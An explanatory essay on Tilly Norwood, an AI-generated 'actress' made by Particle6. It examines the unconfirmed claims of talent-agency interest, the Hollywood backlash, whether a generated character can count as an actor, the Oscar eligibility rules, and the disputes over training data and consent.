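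But the longer-term plan Van der Velden describes leaves little for an agent to do. "Tilly is my Mickey Mouse, and I am building the next Disney," she told Priestley. Disney owns Mickey Mouse, makes the films and negotiates the licences itself. Particle6 has set out to do the same with *Misaligned*. An agent for Tilly would have to negotiate with the company that owns the character, produces the film and would pay the agent's commission. That is close to the mixing of employer and employment agent that California set out to prevent in 1913.

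An expert interviewed in *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood Isn’t Real* (2025), from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, expected the character to end up in brand promotions and asked, "She can be signed by a talent agency, but then what?" One question in the interview is whether the character is closer to the Green M&M, a mascot for sweets, than to Taylor Swift. Mascots can be very successful. Lu do Magalu, a computer-generated spokeswoman for a Brazilian retailer, had more than eight million Instagram followers in September 2025. But the retailer created Lu to sell its own goods and doesn't need anyone to find her work.

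### How a possibility became a bidding war

In July, Broadcast International reported discussions "to see if talent agencies want to sign up" the character. The cautious wording suggests that Particle6 was approaching agencies, or was about to, and did not yet know how they would respond.

Van der Velden's promise in Zurich to announce an agency implied that at least one had agreed or was close to agreeing. TheWrap's *AI ‘Actress’ Tilly Norwood Will Be Signed by an Agency* pointed out that she did not say whether it was one of Hollywood's major firms. The article also reported that the character had just over 1,400 followers on Instagram and 16 friends on Facebook, where its latest post, from 30 July, had ten likes.

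These numbers don't disprove the claim, since agents sometimes sign unknowns, but they make it unlikely that agencies wanted the character for its audience. Any agent interested before Zurich must have been drawn by the technology, the company or the novelty. Most of the audience came later, after the reports about agents had made the character famous.

Deadline's headline about agents circling the character made it sound as if agencies were pursuing Particle6, when the approach had gone the other way. Vulture, New York magazine's entertainment site, complained that Deadline had called the news a "revelation" and "published the supposed interest as fact without verification". The complaint seems fair. Deadline had a public statement from the character's owner, who stood to gain if people believed it, and the headline repeated the claim without attribution.

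On 29 September, two days after the panel, Davis (2025) went further in Entrepreneur. *She's an Actor About to Be Signed By a Talent Agency* reported that a signing was imminent, according to the character's "management", which was Van der Velden's own company. Out's *Hollywood celebs react to AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood controversy* described the character only as "allegedly pursued" and called the trade reports bizarre. Dozens of articles about agency interest soon appeared, but they added no new witnesses. No agent said, even anonymously, that their firm wanted the character.

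One post on an anonymous blog, *Week 5/6 Talent Agency Signs AI Actress Tilly Norwood* (2025), states that a major agency, "widely reported" to be Creative Artists Agency (CAA), signed the character in September 2025. It also mentions an unnamed agent who called this a "paradigm shift". The post is almost certainly wrong. The trade press was covering the character daily and would almost certainly have reported a signing by one of the largest agencies in Hollywood, and Van der Velden was still describing talks with several agencies in November.

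### The agencies that said no

The leaders of WME, one of Hollywood's largest agencies, said they would not sign the character at a conference run by TheWrap on Tuesday 30 September, the day SAG-AFTRA issued its statement. "We represent humans," co-chairman Richard Weitz said, according to TheWrap's *WME Won’t Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025). He told the audience that if the character had a future, it would not be at WME, and that the agency did not want to see the best of its actors "put in an AI model". The other co-chairman, Christian Muirhead, said there was "no light in the eyes".

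Weitz also said, "We weren't approached by her," presumably referring to the character's owners. This means that WME, an obvious choice for anyone hoping to launch a film star, was not among the agencies in Van der Velden's talks. She had never said that it was, so the two accounts are compatible, but his remark leaves fewer agencies that could have been interested.

Leslie Siebert, president of the Gersh Agency, gave a similar answer to Variety the same day. She called the creation "frightening" and said, "We're not going to be that agency", according to The Express Tribune's *Gersh Agency President rejects representing AI Actress Tilly Norwood*. She did not say whether anybody had asked Gersh to represent the character.

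Neither firm ruled out representing an AI actor later. Siebert said the question would keep coming up and that agencies had to work out how to deal with it properly. Mark Shapiro, WME's president, called the idea ridiculous but predicted that an AI actor would come "at some point" and said that this was not WME's business "right now". In *Split Screen*, an opinion column in The Contrarian, the filmmaker Azza Cohen took Siebert's caution as a warning sign and predicted that Gersh would "slide in" once representing AI characters had become normal. That is possible, but Gersh had not done so by December 2026. The executives' clients were furious that week, which gave them a strong reason to refuse publicly, so their statements are better evidence of what agencies would do in public than of what their staff had been discussing in private.

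Cohen's column also repeats what an agent for several A-list stars told Variety. The agent, whom Variety did not name, was not worried because "only one producer" had brought the character up. This is a single anecdote from someone who would not want to alarm clients, but it suggests little demand from producers, which an agency would need before it could earn any commission.

### What became of the promised announcement

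In November 2025 Van der Velden gave Deadline an update, which the entertainment site mxdwn quoted. "There are so many that we're talking to," she said of the agencies. "It's not one specific one that's pulled away or come back into the picture." She also said that her company had been "absolutely inundated" with requests from top talent and was talking to Academy Award-winning writers, directors and actors who wanted to explore AI.

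Her answer was meant to show that the backlash had not cost her a deal, but it does not fit well with what she had said in Zurich. If one agency had been close enough to signing in September for her to promise an announcement, then by November it should have signed, withdrawn or still been negotiating. Instead she described many conversations with no agency in the lead, which sounds more like the exploratory talks of July than the nearly finished deal of September.

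The talks may also have covered more than Tilly Norwood. At its launch, Xicoia said it was working with several Hollywood stars who wanted to appear younger on screen, and with the estates of dead performers. Agents normally handle such matters for their clients, so an agency could have had reason to meet Van der Velden about its own clients' likenesses without wanting to represent her character. She has not separated the two kinds of meeting in her public remarks, and someone describing both together could honestly say that agencies were interested.

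In December she said the company had turned down all traditional film and television roles, which limited what an agent could do for the character. An agency's main business is finding such roles, and a client who refuses them all leaves it with advertising, public appearances and productions made with AI. TheWrap noted that her comment came after multiple agencies had turned the character down. She may have been presenting a necessity as a choice, though the policy also responded to actors who feared for their jobs.

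By March 2026 she was citing directors who were working with the character as her example of Hollywood's interest, and she still did not name an agency. The trade magazine FEED's *IBC ISSUE 2026 Newsletter* (2026), a special issue for the Amsterdam broadcasting conference, still repeated the claim that the character had attracted interest from talent agencies.

Van der Velden returned to the Zurich Film Festival in September 2026, a year after her original promise. According to The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*, she said that Particle6 had grown eightfold and now had four departments. It was making advertising, film and television, taking part in co-productions and advising other studios on using AI. She was also working with Rob Minkoff, a director of the original *The Lion King*, on a partly AI-made film called *Snow Dogs*. The article mentions no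 agency, which suggests that Particle6 had reached Hollywood directors and paying customers without one.

The Tilly Norwood studio was still adding staff to manage its characters. On 1 December 2026, *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer* (Creamer, 2026) reported that Jeremiah Krage had become head of character and Laura Hafes scripted producer.

By early December 2026 no agency had announced that it represented Tilly Norwood, and Van der Velden had not named one. A secret contract is possible but would make little sense, because much of an agency's value to her would have been the publicity. Most likely, she had preliminary talks with some agencies in 2025 and, in Zurich, described them as much further along than they were. A smaller firm may also have been seriously considering the character and lost its nerve over that weekend. Her November remark counts against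 this, but she might not have wanted to publicize a rejection.

### Why actors threatened to leave

The calls for a boycott began before anyone knew whether an agency was involved. Melissa Barrera called for actors to drop the agent responsible. Natasha Lyonne, the star of *Russian Doll*, went further, writing that any agency that engaged in this "should be boycotted by all guilds", meaning the Hollywood unions. Lyonne had co-founded an AI film studio, so she was evidently not objecting to every use of AI in film.

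The argument behind both calls is that an agent cannot serve a human actor and her AI-generated competitor equally well. If a producer asked an agency for a young woman to play a supporting part, the agency would have to choose between suggesting an actress who can make one film at a time and a character that can appear in any number at once and never ages or falls ill. Each job for the character might pay less, but the agency could collect commission on many more jobs. The agency would also know what its human clients charge, which would be useful to anyone trying to undercut them.

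Agencies could reply that they have always represented rivals. A large firm may have dozens of actresses who could play the same part, and nobody considers this a betrayal, because the firm does better when any of them is in demand. Some agencies also represent athletes, authors and companies, and a client has no right to choose the agency's other clients.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because human rivals share an interest in high pay and decent conditions. If one actress wins a better contract, her agent can ask for the same terms for the next. The owner of a generated character gains from undercutting those terms, since the character appeals to producers mainly because it costs less and needs no trailer, rest or insurance. Weitz's comment about AI models points to another conflict. If actors believe that software was trained on their performances without permission, some may want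 to take action against the companies that profit from it, and their agent could hardly help them while representing one of those companies.

Van der Velden answers that the character and human actors do not compete. She told FEED that she would use it in AI productions but "not to replace the real", and that she saw it "more as animation". If she keeps to this, most of the conflict disappears, because no actress would lose a conventional part to the character. But most of the agent's job would disappear too, and the character is worth most to an agency in the roles where it would compete with the agency's other clients.

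Agencies also knew that a boycott could work. In April 2019 thousands of members of the Writers Guild of America fired their agents at the union's request. They objected to other conflicts of interest, namely the fees that agencies collected directly from studios and the agencies' stakes in production companies. The dispute with the major agencies lasted nearly two years, until WME became the last of them to accept the guild's terms in February 2021. Commission on a character with 1,400 followers was a poor reason to risk a similar dispute with actors.

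### Earlier deals for characters and AI singers

CAA did sign a computer-generated character, Lil Miquela, in 2020, five years before the blog said it had signed Tilly Norwood. Lil Miquela is a virtual influencer, an invented young woman who posts pictures of her life on Instagram and advertises real products. Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, owned the character and wrote its posts, so CAA's client in practice was Brud. It was therefore quite plausible in 2025 that an agency might sign Tilly Norwood, and Van der Velden did not need to invent a new kind of contract.

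Lil Miquela also had advantages that Tilly Norwood lacked. It had about two million Instagram followers when CAA signed it and had already appeared in fashion campaigns, so the agency had an audience to sell and a line of business that was already paying. It was mainly an advertising property, so few actors would have seen it as a competitor. The deal also came three years before the 2023 strike made AI one of the most sensitive subjects in Hollywood. UVA Darden's interview names Lil Miquela as a similar case but is sceptical even of the successful examples. It suggests that people are often more interested in their own reactions to such characters than in the characters themselves, and that the characters struggle to break through and compete with humans.

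Xania Monet, an AI-generated R&B singer, is a closer match in time. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and turns them into songs with Suno, the music generator that Particle6 later used for *Take the Lead*. In September 2025, the month of the Zurich panel, the music company Hallwood Media signed a record deal for Monet, reportedly worth millions of dollars.

A record deal differs from representation by an agent. A record company invests in recordings and hopes to earn the money back from sales and streaming, whereas an agent looks for work for the artist and takes a share of the pay. California's Act exempts people who procure only recording contracts from needing an agency licence. The songs also had listeners already, so Hallwood could judge what it was buying. Jones is a human author with her own words to sell, which makes it easier to say whom the company signed.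 The deal is good evidence that a business will pay for a generated performer that has found an audience, but it does not show that agents wanted one without an audience.

### An agent who chose the studios instead

A year after the uproar, a former agent started a business to represent companies that make films with AI, rather than AI characters. Dante DeSario, formerly of United Talent Agency (UTA), another large Hollywood firm, launched Collage in October 2026 with Michael Lambert, a veteran media investor. *Collage Wants to Navigate New AI Studios Through the Hollywood System* (Cheng, 2026) describes it as a management firm for new AI studios. DeSario said he hoped to be "the bridge" between traditional Hollywood and "these new types of artists and companies".

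When OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora in 2024, the company turned down DeSario's request to try it. He knew that seven filmmakers had early access, so he made phone calls pretending to work for OpenAI until he had their contact details. Those contacts became the basis of Collage.

DeSario's choice of clients avoids several of the problems that Tilly Norwood posed. An AI studio has owners who can sign a contract, take advice and dismiss their manager. It also needs introductions to distributors and financiers, which someone with his background can supply. Actors may still dislike what the studio makes, but their own agent is not also representing an AI-generated rival. Particle6, the AI studio behind Tilly Norwood, would fit more easily among Collage's clients than the character would at an actors' agency.

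## Whether a generated character can be an actor

When SAG-AFTRA said in September 2025 that Tilly Norwood was "not an actor", it gave reasons that amount to a short argument:

1. Acting draws on life experience and emotion.
2. The character has neither.
3. So the character is not an actor.

The union didn't state the first premise, but its remark that the character had "no life experience to draw from", which The A.V. Club quotes, counts against calling the character an actor only if actors need such experience. For the conclusion to follow, the premise must also hold for every actor. If most actors use their feelings but a few manage without, a character with no feelings could still be an unusual kind of actor.

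The second premise is hard to dispute. The character's past is a backstory that Particle6 wrote, and there is no good evidence that the software feels anything about the scenes it generates. Theatre people have argued about the first premise since the eighteenth century.

Sean Astin, the union's president, told NPR (2025) that the character was "not an actual human performer". If "actor" means a human who performs, no software could qualify. Many people use the word that way, but the definition doesn't explain what a machine would lack if it could do everything else that actors do.

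### Diderot's unfeeling actor

Diderot's *The Paradox of Acting* is the best-known attack on the idea that actors must feel. The French philosopher drafted the dialogue in 1773, and it was first printed in 1830, long after his death. Its main speaker argues that great actors do not feel the emotions they show. He calls the tendency to be easily moved "sensibility", and says that "in complete absence of sensibility is the possibility of a sublime actor".

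His main reason is that actors have to repeat themselves. An actor full of real passion might be magnificent on the first night and "cold as marble" by the third. One who works from observation and memory has practised each cry many times and knows on which syllable to weep, and so can repeat the performance every night and usually improves it.

Diderot also tells stories about actors he had seen or heard of. Le Kain, playing a man who has just killed his mother, came out of a tomb trembling, noticed an actress's diamond earring on the floor and pushed it towards the wings with his foot. A married couple who detested each other whispered insults between the lines of a love scene while the audience applauded. The English actor David Garrick could change his expression from delight to despair in a few seconds, and Diderot did not believe that Garrick felt those emotions as he showed them.

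These stories show that an actor can have attention to spare, but they don't prove that Le Kain felt nothing. Henry Irving, the Victorian actor who wrote the preface to the English edition, thought that tears were "true art" if the actor could produce and control them at will. The Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski went further in a passage that the Australian site Switzer quotes against Tilly Norwood. He wrote that an actor who stops using his own feelings is in effect "killing the person" he portrays. Actors have succeeded with both approaches, which suggests that feeling is one method of acting and not a requirement. That is enough to refute the part of the union's first premise about emotion.

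Diderot does, however, agree with the union about experience. He says that nature gives an actor looks, voice and judgement, but that these need years on the stage, hard work and "the knowledge of the human heart". He recalls that two of the finest players of his day began "like automata" and improved with practice. He says something similar about writers, who cannot describe a loss until they can remember it calmly. An actor with no past would have nothing to remember, so the union could drop emotion from its argument and reach the same conclusion from experience alone.

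A defender of the character might answer that training can substitute for experience. Video generators have learned from far more footage than any actor could watch, and "the study of the great models" is on Diderot's list. But Diderot thought a mere mimic would never be better than tolerable. He also wanted the actor to have "an unmoved and disinterested onlooker" inside who watches the performance and corrects it. When Particle6 makes a video from prompts, Van der Velden is that onlooker, because the software cannot reliably detect when a line sounds wrong.

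The union's complaint about "stolen performances" supports the same conclusion. If the union is right about the training data, the human experience behind the character's expressions belongs to the performers in the footage.

### Acting as something done on purpose

Another way to define acting is by what a person does. On this view, someone acts when she deliberately behaves as somebody else, or as herself in an imagined situation, for an audience. Her feelings don't matter, so Le Kain was acting while he kicked the earring aside. A grieving widow who doesn't know a camera is running is not acting, despite her experience and emotion.

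Film complicates this definition, because viewers can see a performance that nobody gave. A baby on screen cries because it is hungry, and the film-makers make the crying part of a story. Around 1920 the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov reportedly paired the same shot of an actor's blank face with a shot of a bowl of soup and then one of a coffin, and audiences admired how well the actor conveyed hunger and grief. If the story is true, the editing created much of that performance.

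A video that Particle6 makes from prompts alone is close to Kuleshov's case. Van der Velden keeps the version closest to the effect she wants, much as a director chooses between takes. But nobody behaves as Tilly Norwood. The software produces the gestures, and there is little reason to think it is trying to convince anyone of anything.

The live version is harder to classify. A language model is instructed to play Tilly Norwood and adapts what it says to the person it is talking to, which seems much like deliberate acting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute aims to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well, and by that standard the model might count as playing a part. But then the model would be the actor and Tilly Norwood its role, so switching to another supplier's model would mean recasting the role.

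### Character, puppet, cartoon, tool or new medium

Both sides call Tilly Norwood a character, which explains why "actress" can seem both right and wrong. Tilly Norwood is an actress in the way that Sherlock Holmes is a detective, within a story, and nobody can hire Holmes to investigate a real crime. By looking for an agent, Van der Velden treated this fictional occupation as a job in the real labour market. TechRadar's *Tilly Norwood is no more an actress than ChatGPT is a person* objects to this confusion of fiction with reality, after a television presenter casually used "actress" on air.

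Northeastern University's *AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood has created a Hollywood firestorm* calls the character an "artificial intelligence tool". That confuses the character with the image generator, which is the tool people used to make Tilly Norwood.

Charles Pulliam-Moore argued in The Verge that Tilly Norwood is "a digital puppet". In the article, which Briefly reproduces, he saw an "intellectual dishonesty" in calling the character an actress, because it cannot think, act or make decisions independently and will do whatever Xicoia wants. He thought this obedience was part of the sales pitch, and pointed to a male character in *AI Commissioner* who loves Tilly because "she'll do anything I say". He also thought the publicity was meant to make AI actors seem normal and inevitable before anyone had shown they could do the work. He noted that an Italian producer, Andrea Iervolino, announced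 an AI film director only days later.

Promoting a puppet as a person is not dishonest in itself. Kermit the Frog has given interviews for decades, and adults know that a puppeteer operates him. Pulliam-Moore's complaint about autonomy is stronger, because Particle6 has said that the character will one day think and act for itself, and puppeteers don't normally say that about their puppets.

The comparison with a puppet also works better for ownership than for movement. A puppeteer controls each turn of the puppet's head, while the operator of a prompted video asks for a result and the software fills in hundreds of small movements that nobody chose. Xicoia can reject any clip, but this gives it much looser control over the character than a puppeteer has over a puppet.

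Animation may be a closer match for the prompted videos, and Van der Velden often makes the comparison. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025), which awards the Oscars, defined an animated film in its rulebook as one that gives characters "the illusion of life" through movement created "by any human means". It described animation as a human craft that draws a performance out of inanimate objects. Whether a typed prompt counts as "human means" is open to argument. The accepted meaning of animation was also changing as she made the comparison. A year earlier, the Academy's *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) required a frame-by-frame technique and stated that motion capture and live puppetry were not animation by themselves. Under those rules, a film in which Van der Velden simply acted and software replaced her appearance would probably not have qualified.

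In her Instagram statement, Van der Velden said she preferred to treat AI characters as a separate genre, like animation or puppetry. She compared making the character to "drawing a character, writing a role or shaping a performance", and hoped AI would join "the wider artistic family" alongside theatre, film, painting and music (Fortune, 2025).

"Medium" would be a better word than "genre", since a generated character can appear in a comedy or a horror film. With that correction, much of her case is reasonable, because people don't judge a cartoon rabbit by how closely it resembles a real one. But a separate medium should have its own vocabulary and standards, and she borrowed those of live acting when she called the character the next Scarlett Johansson. She also told Variety that "the age of synthetic actors" had already arrived. The character's promoters can't ask people to judge it as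 something new and also claim the status of a film actress for it.

Whatever Tilly Norwood is called, there is still the question of who is speaking when the character speaks. Arelí Rocha, a doctoral student who researches how people construct ideas of personhood, raised this question of voicing in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers*. The answer depends on how Particle6 is operating the character at the time.

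### Six cases

The table applies three tests to six kinds of performance. The union's test is experience and emotion, Diderot's is judgement and control, and the third is deliberate behaviour before an audience. The table also suggests whom to credit.

| Case | Who has experience or emotion to draw on? | Who supplies judgement and control? | Who performs on purpose? | Who should get the credit? |
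|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand puppet | Puppeteer | Puppeteer | Puppeteer | Puppeteer |
| Drawn character with a human voice | Voice actor and animators | Voice actor and animators | Voice actor; animators more slowly | Voice actor and animators |
| Performance-captured role | Actor | Actor and animators | Actor | Actor, with the animators |
| Fully generated replica of a dead actor | The dead actor, in earlier roles | Film-makers | Nobody | Film-makers, naming the source of the likeness |
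| Tilly Norwood with a human driving its movements | Human driver | Driver and software operators | Human driver | Driver as performer, operators for the image |
| Live Tilly Norwood, unscripted | Nobody | Prompt writers, but only beforehand | Nobody, unless software can have aims | Prompt writers and engineers |

A hand puppet's performance comes from the puppeteer's hand and voice, and all three tests give that result. For a drawn character, a voice actor and animators share the work. Robin Williams improvised much of the Genie's dialogue in Disney's *Aladdin* (1992), and Eric Goldberg led the animators who drew a body to go with it. Both men were performing, although Goldberg did so over many months and Williams in minutes.

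A performance-captured role looks like animation but is mostly acting. Andy Serkis played Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the other actors responded to him on set. Animators shaped much of Gollum's face by hand, using film of Serkis as a guide, so they deserve some of the credit. James Cameron, whose *Avatar* films rely on performance capture, called generated actors "horrifying" and the opposite of what he does. He starts with a human performance, whereas prompting generates one from a description.

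A film can recreate a dead actor with or without another actor's performance. In *Rogue One* (2016), Guy Henry played Grand Moff Tarkin and the effects team gave him the face of Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, so the performance was Henry's. The coming film *As Deep as the Grave* will use an AI-generated likeness of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, call it the most prominent case so far of AI "generating" a performer who could not be there. If no stand-in supplied the movements, the film-makers would have assembled the performance from Kilmer's appearance and voice. Crediting him with choices he never made would be misleading, even though viewers would recognise his face.

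Van der Velden's work on the character falls between the cases of Gollum and Tarkin. When she acts a scene and software covers her with Tilly Norwood's face and body, she is the actor and Tilly Norwood is her role. Diderot accepts a comparison between an actor and children who play ghosts by groaning under a sheet on a broomstick. He also describes the actress Clairon as the soul inside a huge figure, at once "the little Clairon" and "the great Agrippina". Van der Velden's arrangement is similar, with software in place of the sheet. She had done something like it before with Miss Holland, and nobody described Miss Holland as an actress looking for an agent.

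The human performer deserves more credit when the software keeps more of her performance. She gave the performance if the software closely copies her timing and expressions, but only part of it if the software replaces her voice and smooths out her face. In *Take the Lead*, for example, a music generator produced the singing, so her contribution was mainly physical.

Like the fully generated replica, the unscripted live version has no human performer, and nobody checks the result before the audience sees it. The company's staff gave the character a temperament in advance, but nobody chose the remark about "very small treasons" that it made in Lisbon. Diderot described a similar lack of planning in a rival type of actress. Mademoiselle Dumesnil, he wrote, went on stage without knowing what she was going to say, and half the time did not know what she was saying. But she had practised her profession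 for decades and knew that she was on a stage. The live Tilly Norwood is a performance in the sense that people watch and respond to it, but it probably has no performer. The people who wrote the prompt and built the system should get the credit, and the blame when it goes wrong.

### Earlier digital stars

Companies had tried to promote computer-made stars long before generative AI. In 2001 the Japanese games company Square released *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, an animated film with a realistic-looking heroine, Aki Ross. Square hoped to cast the character in different roles in other films. Pulliam-Moore uses this example to argue that Tilly Norwood is not much of a novelty.

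Square planned for Aki Ross to play other women, which gave the word "actress" slightly more meaning than it has for Tilly Norwood, who plays herself in *Misaligned*. But a company can cast a cartoon in different roles without making it an actor. In *Mickey's Christmas Carol* (1983), Mickey Mouse "plays" the clerk Bob Cratchit, and audiences understand this as a joke about a character. Aki Ross also depended on human performers. Ming-Na Wen voiced her, another performer's recorded movements drove much of her body, and animators did the rest. Square closed the studio after the film lost a great deal of money, and the planned acting career never happened.

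Hatsune Miku has been far more successful, although few people would mistake the character for a human. Crypton Future Media, a company in Sapporo, launched it in 2007 as a program that sings whatever tune and words a user enters. The voice comes from recordings of the actress Saki Fujita, and the packaging showed a teenage girl with long turquoise hair. Fans wrote thousands of songs, and the character now appears at concerts as a projected image alongside human musicians.

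Miku is good evidence for Van der Velden's claim that people can enjoy an artificial performer on its own terms. People variously call Miku an instrument, a cartoon and a singer, and this causes little trouble because the human contributions are easy to find. Songwriters put their names on their songs, and fans know who Fujita is. Tilly Norwood has a realistic face and a company that speaks as the character, so it is much harder to tell who did what.

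The comedy *Simone* (2002) is about this problem. Al Pacino plays a failing director whose leading lady walks out. He replaces her with a computer-generated woman and tells the world that she is a real, very private actress. He speaks her lines and makes her gestures himself, and the computer converts them into hers. She becomes a huge star, but he cannot claim credit for her acting without admitting the fraud. When he destroys her, the police accuse him of murder.

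In *Simone*, a director passes off a computer-generated actress as a real woman. Van der Velden has never pretended that Tilly Norwood is human, so the film is more useful here as a story about credit. The director gives the performance himself, but the public gives the award to Simone, who does not exist. The film-makers also hid a performer, since a human model, Rachel Roberts, played the supposedly artificial star.

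### What the Oscars allow

In March 2026 an Instagram post in Tilly Norwood's name announced the character's music video and added, "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" Less than two months later, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limited the acting awards to roles credited in the film's legal billing and "demonstrably performed by humans with their ...". The rule covers films released in 2026, which compete for the awards in 2027.

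NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) concluded that Tilly Norwood could not win Best Actress any time soon. The Academy told NPR that its rules had always developed alongside technologies such as sound, colour and CGI, and that AI was no different. So the Academy shares Van der Velden's view of AI as another film-making technique, but agrees with the union that only humans can act.

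The rule is narrower than headlines about an "AI ban" suggested. Screenplays must also have human authors, but Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* (2026) notes that film-makers may still use generative AI elsewhere, including in visual effects. The rulebook says that such tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and the Academy may ask how a production used them. Adrien Brody won Best Actor in 2025 for *The Brutalist* after software had refined his Hungarian pronunciation, and the new wording does not clearly exclude such a performance. Some critics called the change a half measure that affected only the categories AI was least likely to win. One commenter thought it had a practical purpose because a company would struggle to advertise an AI actor that could not compete with humans for awards.

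Applied to the six cases, the wording seems to allow more than voters have rewarded. A credited puppeteer is a human performing a role, but George Lucas reportedly campaigned without success for Frank Oz to be nominated for Yoda in *The Empire Strikes Back*. Voice actors and performance-capture actors also seem to qualify, but Serkis was never nominated for Gollum. Scarlett Johansson won best actress at the 2013 Rome Film Festival for *Her*, in which she only voices an AI system, but she received no Oscar nomination. A fully generated Kilmer would not qualify, because Kilmer did not perform the role, though a stand-in who supplied the performance might.

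Unscripted footage of the live Tilly Norwood would clearly fail the test. The version with a human driver might pass, but the nominee would be Van der Velden. She would have to show that the performance was substantially hers, and a generated voice would make this difficult. The 2025 rulebook already excluded an actor if another actor had dubbed all the dialogue. A voice generator is not another actor, so that clause does not strictly apply, but its reasoning probably does, because the voice is too large a part of a performance for someone else to supply all of it.

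The rule does not settle what counts as acting, since the 2025 rulebook also excluded uncredited performances, and an uncredited actor has still acted. If Particle6 completes *Misaligned* and seeks an acting nomination under the current rule, it would have to put forward the human who played Tilly Norwood, which would be awkward after promoting Tilly Norwood as the star.

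## Whose consent is at stake

The Academy's new rule requires that humans perform an Oscar-nominated role "with their consent". Critics of Tilly Norwood also talk about consent, but they are concerned about different people. SAG-AFTRA is concerned about the performers whose recorded work trained the software. The Scottish actress Briony Monroe is concerned about her own consent, because she believes the character copies her. The British actress and activist Jameela Jamil objects that the character looks like a teenage girl and cannot refuse a scene.

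People often confuse these complaints in public arguments, as when Mara Wilson assumed that software trained on many women must have combined their faces. But a court could find the training legal and still decide that the character copies Monroe, or the reverse, and neither ruling would resolve Jamil's complaint.

### Learning from performers' work

Image generators learn from enormous collections of pictures, usually with captions. During training, the model tries to remove noise added to the pictures, and a program corrects its mistakes by slightly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it. After a vast number of corrections, the weights capture general patterns, such as how light falls on a cheek. Video generators also learn how a picture changes between frames, including how a face moves into a smile. Films contain far more well-lit, convincing close-ups of people crying than home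 videos do, so actors' work is probably more useful for training these models than its share of the footage suggests.

The complaint about training is that developers used performers' work without permission or payment, and that they needed permission because they were building something that could compete with those performers. The Oscar-winning actor Ariana DeBose made the first claim in a statement to NPR, describing technology that "mines from the work of human creatives without consent or pay". The British union Equity was a little more careful. It raised concerns about where the material came from and whether anyone had consented, according to Sobhanian in Loyola Law School's entertainment law review.

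Van der Velden hardly disputes the first premise. She told Halliwell of Reuters in July 2026 that she had limited knowledge of what went into the tools, and that people would have to accept that the tools had been "trained on all of us". Her earlier denials were narrower than they sounded. In a January 2026 Variety essay, which marsmag quotes in *'AI Is Not the Enemy!' AI Avatar Begs for Acceptance*, she wrote, "We didn't train any systems to create Tilly." That is probably accurate, because other companies had already trained the tools Particle6 used, but the complaint is about what those companies did.

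Google told the American broadcaster CNBC in June 2025 that it trains Veo 3, one of the video generators used for Tilly Norwood, on a selection of YouTube videos. In 2024 the technology site 404 Media published a leaked spreadsheet in which Runway, another supplier, appeared to have listed YouTube channels for training, including Disney's and Netflix's. This is hard to reconcile with The Ankler's introduction to its interview with Van der Velden, which named Runway among companies using licensed data and said that she worked only with licensed material. The suppliers have not published full lists of their training material, so outsiders cannot say which performers' work they used.

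Tom's Guide's *I dug into how AI actress Tilly Norwood was trained* blames Particle6 for refusing to release the dataset. If Van der Velden's account is right, Particle6 doesn't have the dataset, and the demand to release it should go to the company's suppliers.

### Why "composite" is the wrong word

Tom's Guide also reports that critics see the character as "a composite puppet" stitched together from actors' work. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton made real composites by exposing several portraits on one photographic plate, and he could have named every sitter. When Van der Velden asked an image generator for symmetrical features and clear skin, it drew on patterns common to a huge number of photographs. Such software doesn't normally fetch a set of faces and blend them, so there is usually no list of women whose faces went into a picture.

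One exception is that models sometimes memorise a picture. Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They chose 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They entered each picture's caption 500 times and found about a hundred near-copies, some of them photographs of real people. So a generator can reproduce somebody's portrait, but this seems to happen rarely and mainly with pictures that appeared many times in training.

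Correcting the word "composite" weakens Wilson's claim about faces but barely affects the union's claim about work, because even a model that keeps only general patterns had to learn them from real performances.

A better objection is that human actors also learn by watching other people, and nobody asks them to pay every performer who influenced them. Hume (2025), in *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, accepts the comparison but argues that people learn within limits that AI lacks. The difference matters most for competition, because an actress who has studied a thousand performances can still take only a few jobs a year, whereas a company can sell its generator to every studio at once. The case for payment is therefore stronger if generated performers take work from the people whose footage trained them. The training lists would show what developers copied, but deciding what they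 owe also requires evidence about jobs.

The complaint also applies to much more than Tilly Norwood. If the training was wrong, an advertiser's using the same software to generate a kitchen was equally wrong. The character draws the anger because it is meant to do the same work as the people in the footage.

### The law on training

American courts are deciding whether AI training is "fair use", a doctrine that allows some copying without a licence. Judges consider, among other things, how different the new use is and whether it damages the market for the original. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), in The Rio Times, describes the law as unsettled. In June 2025, two California judges ruled that AI companies' training was fair use, though one said that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used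 a rival's case summaries to train a legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which The Ankler mentions as a warning to Hollywood, concerned pirated books. None of these disputes involved actors' performances.

UK copyright law allows unlicensed copying for computer analysis only if the purpose is non-commercial research. That seems to favour the performers, but companies can train their models abroad. Getty Images, the picture agency, dropped its main training claim against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court also held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty later got permission to appeal.

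The British government proposed in 2024 to let companies train AI models on any work whose owner had not opted out. Creators were still attacking its policy in June 2026. Their *Open letter to Andy Burnham*, a newly elected Labour MP, complained of "mass theft" by models that then compete with the people whose work they were trained on.

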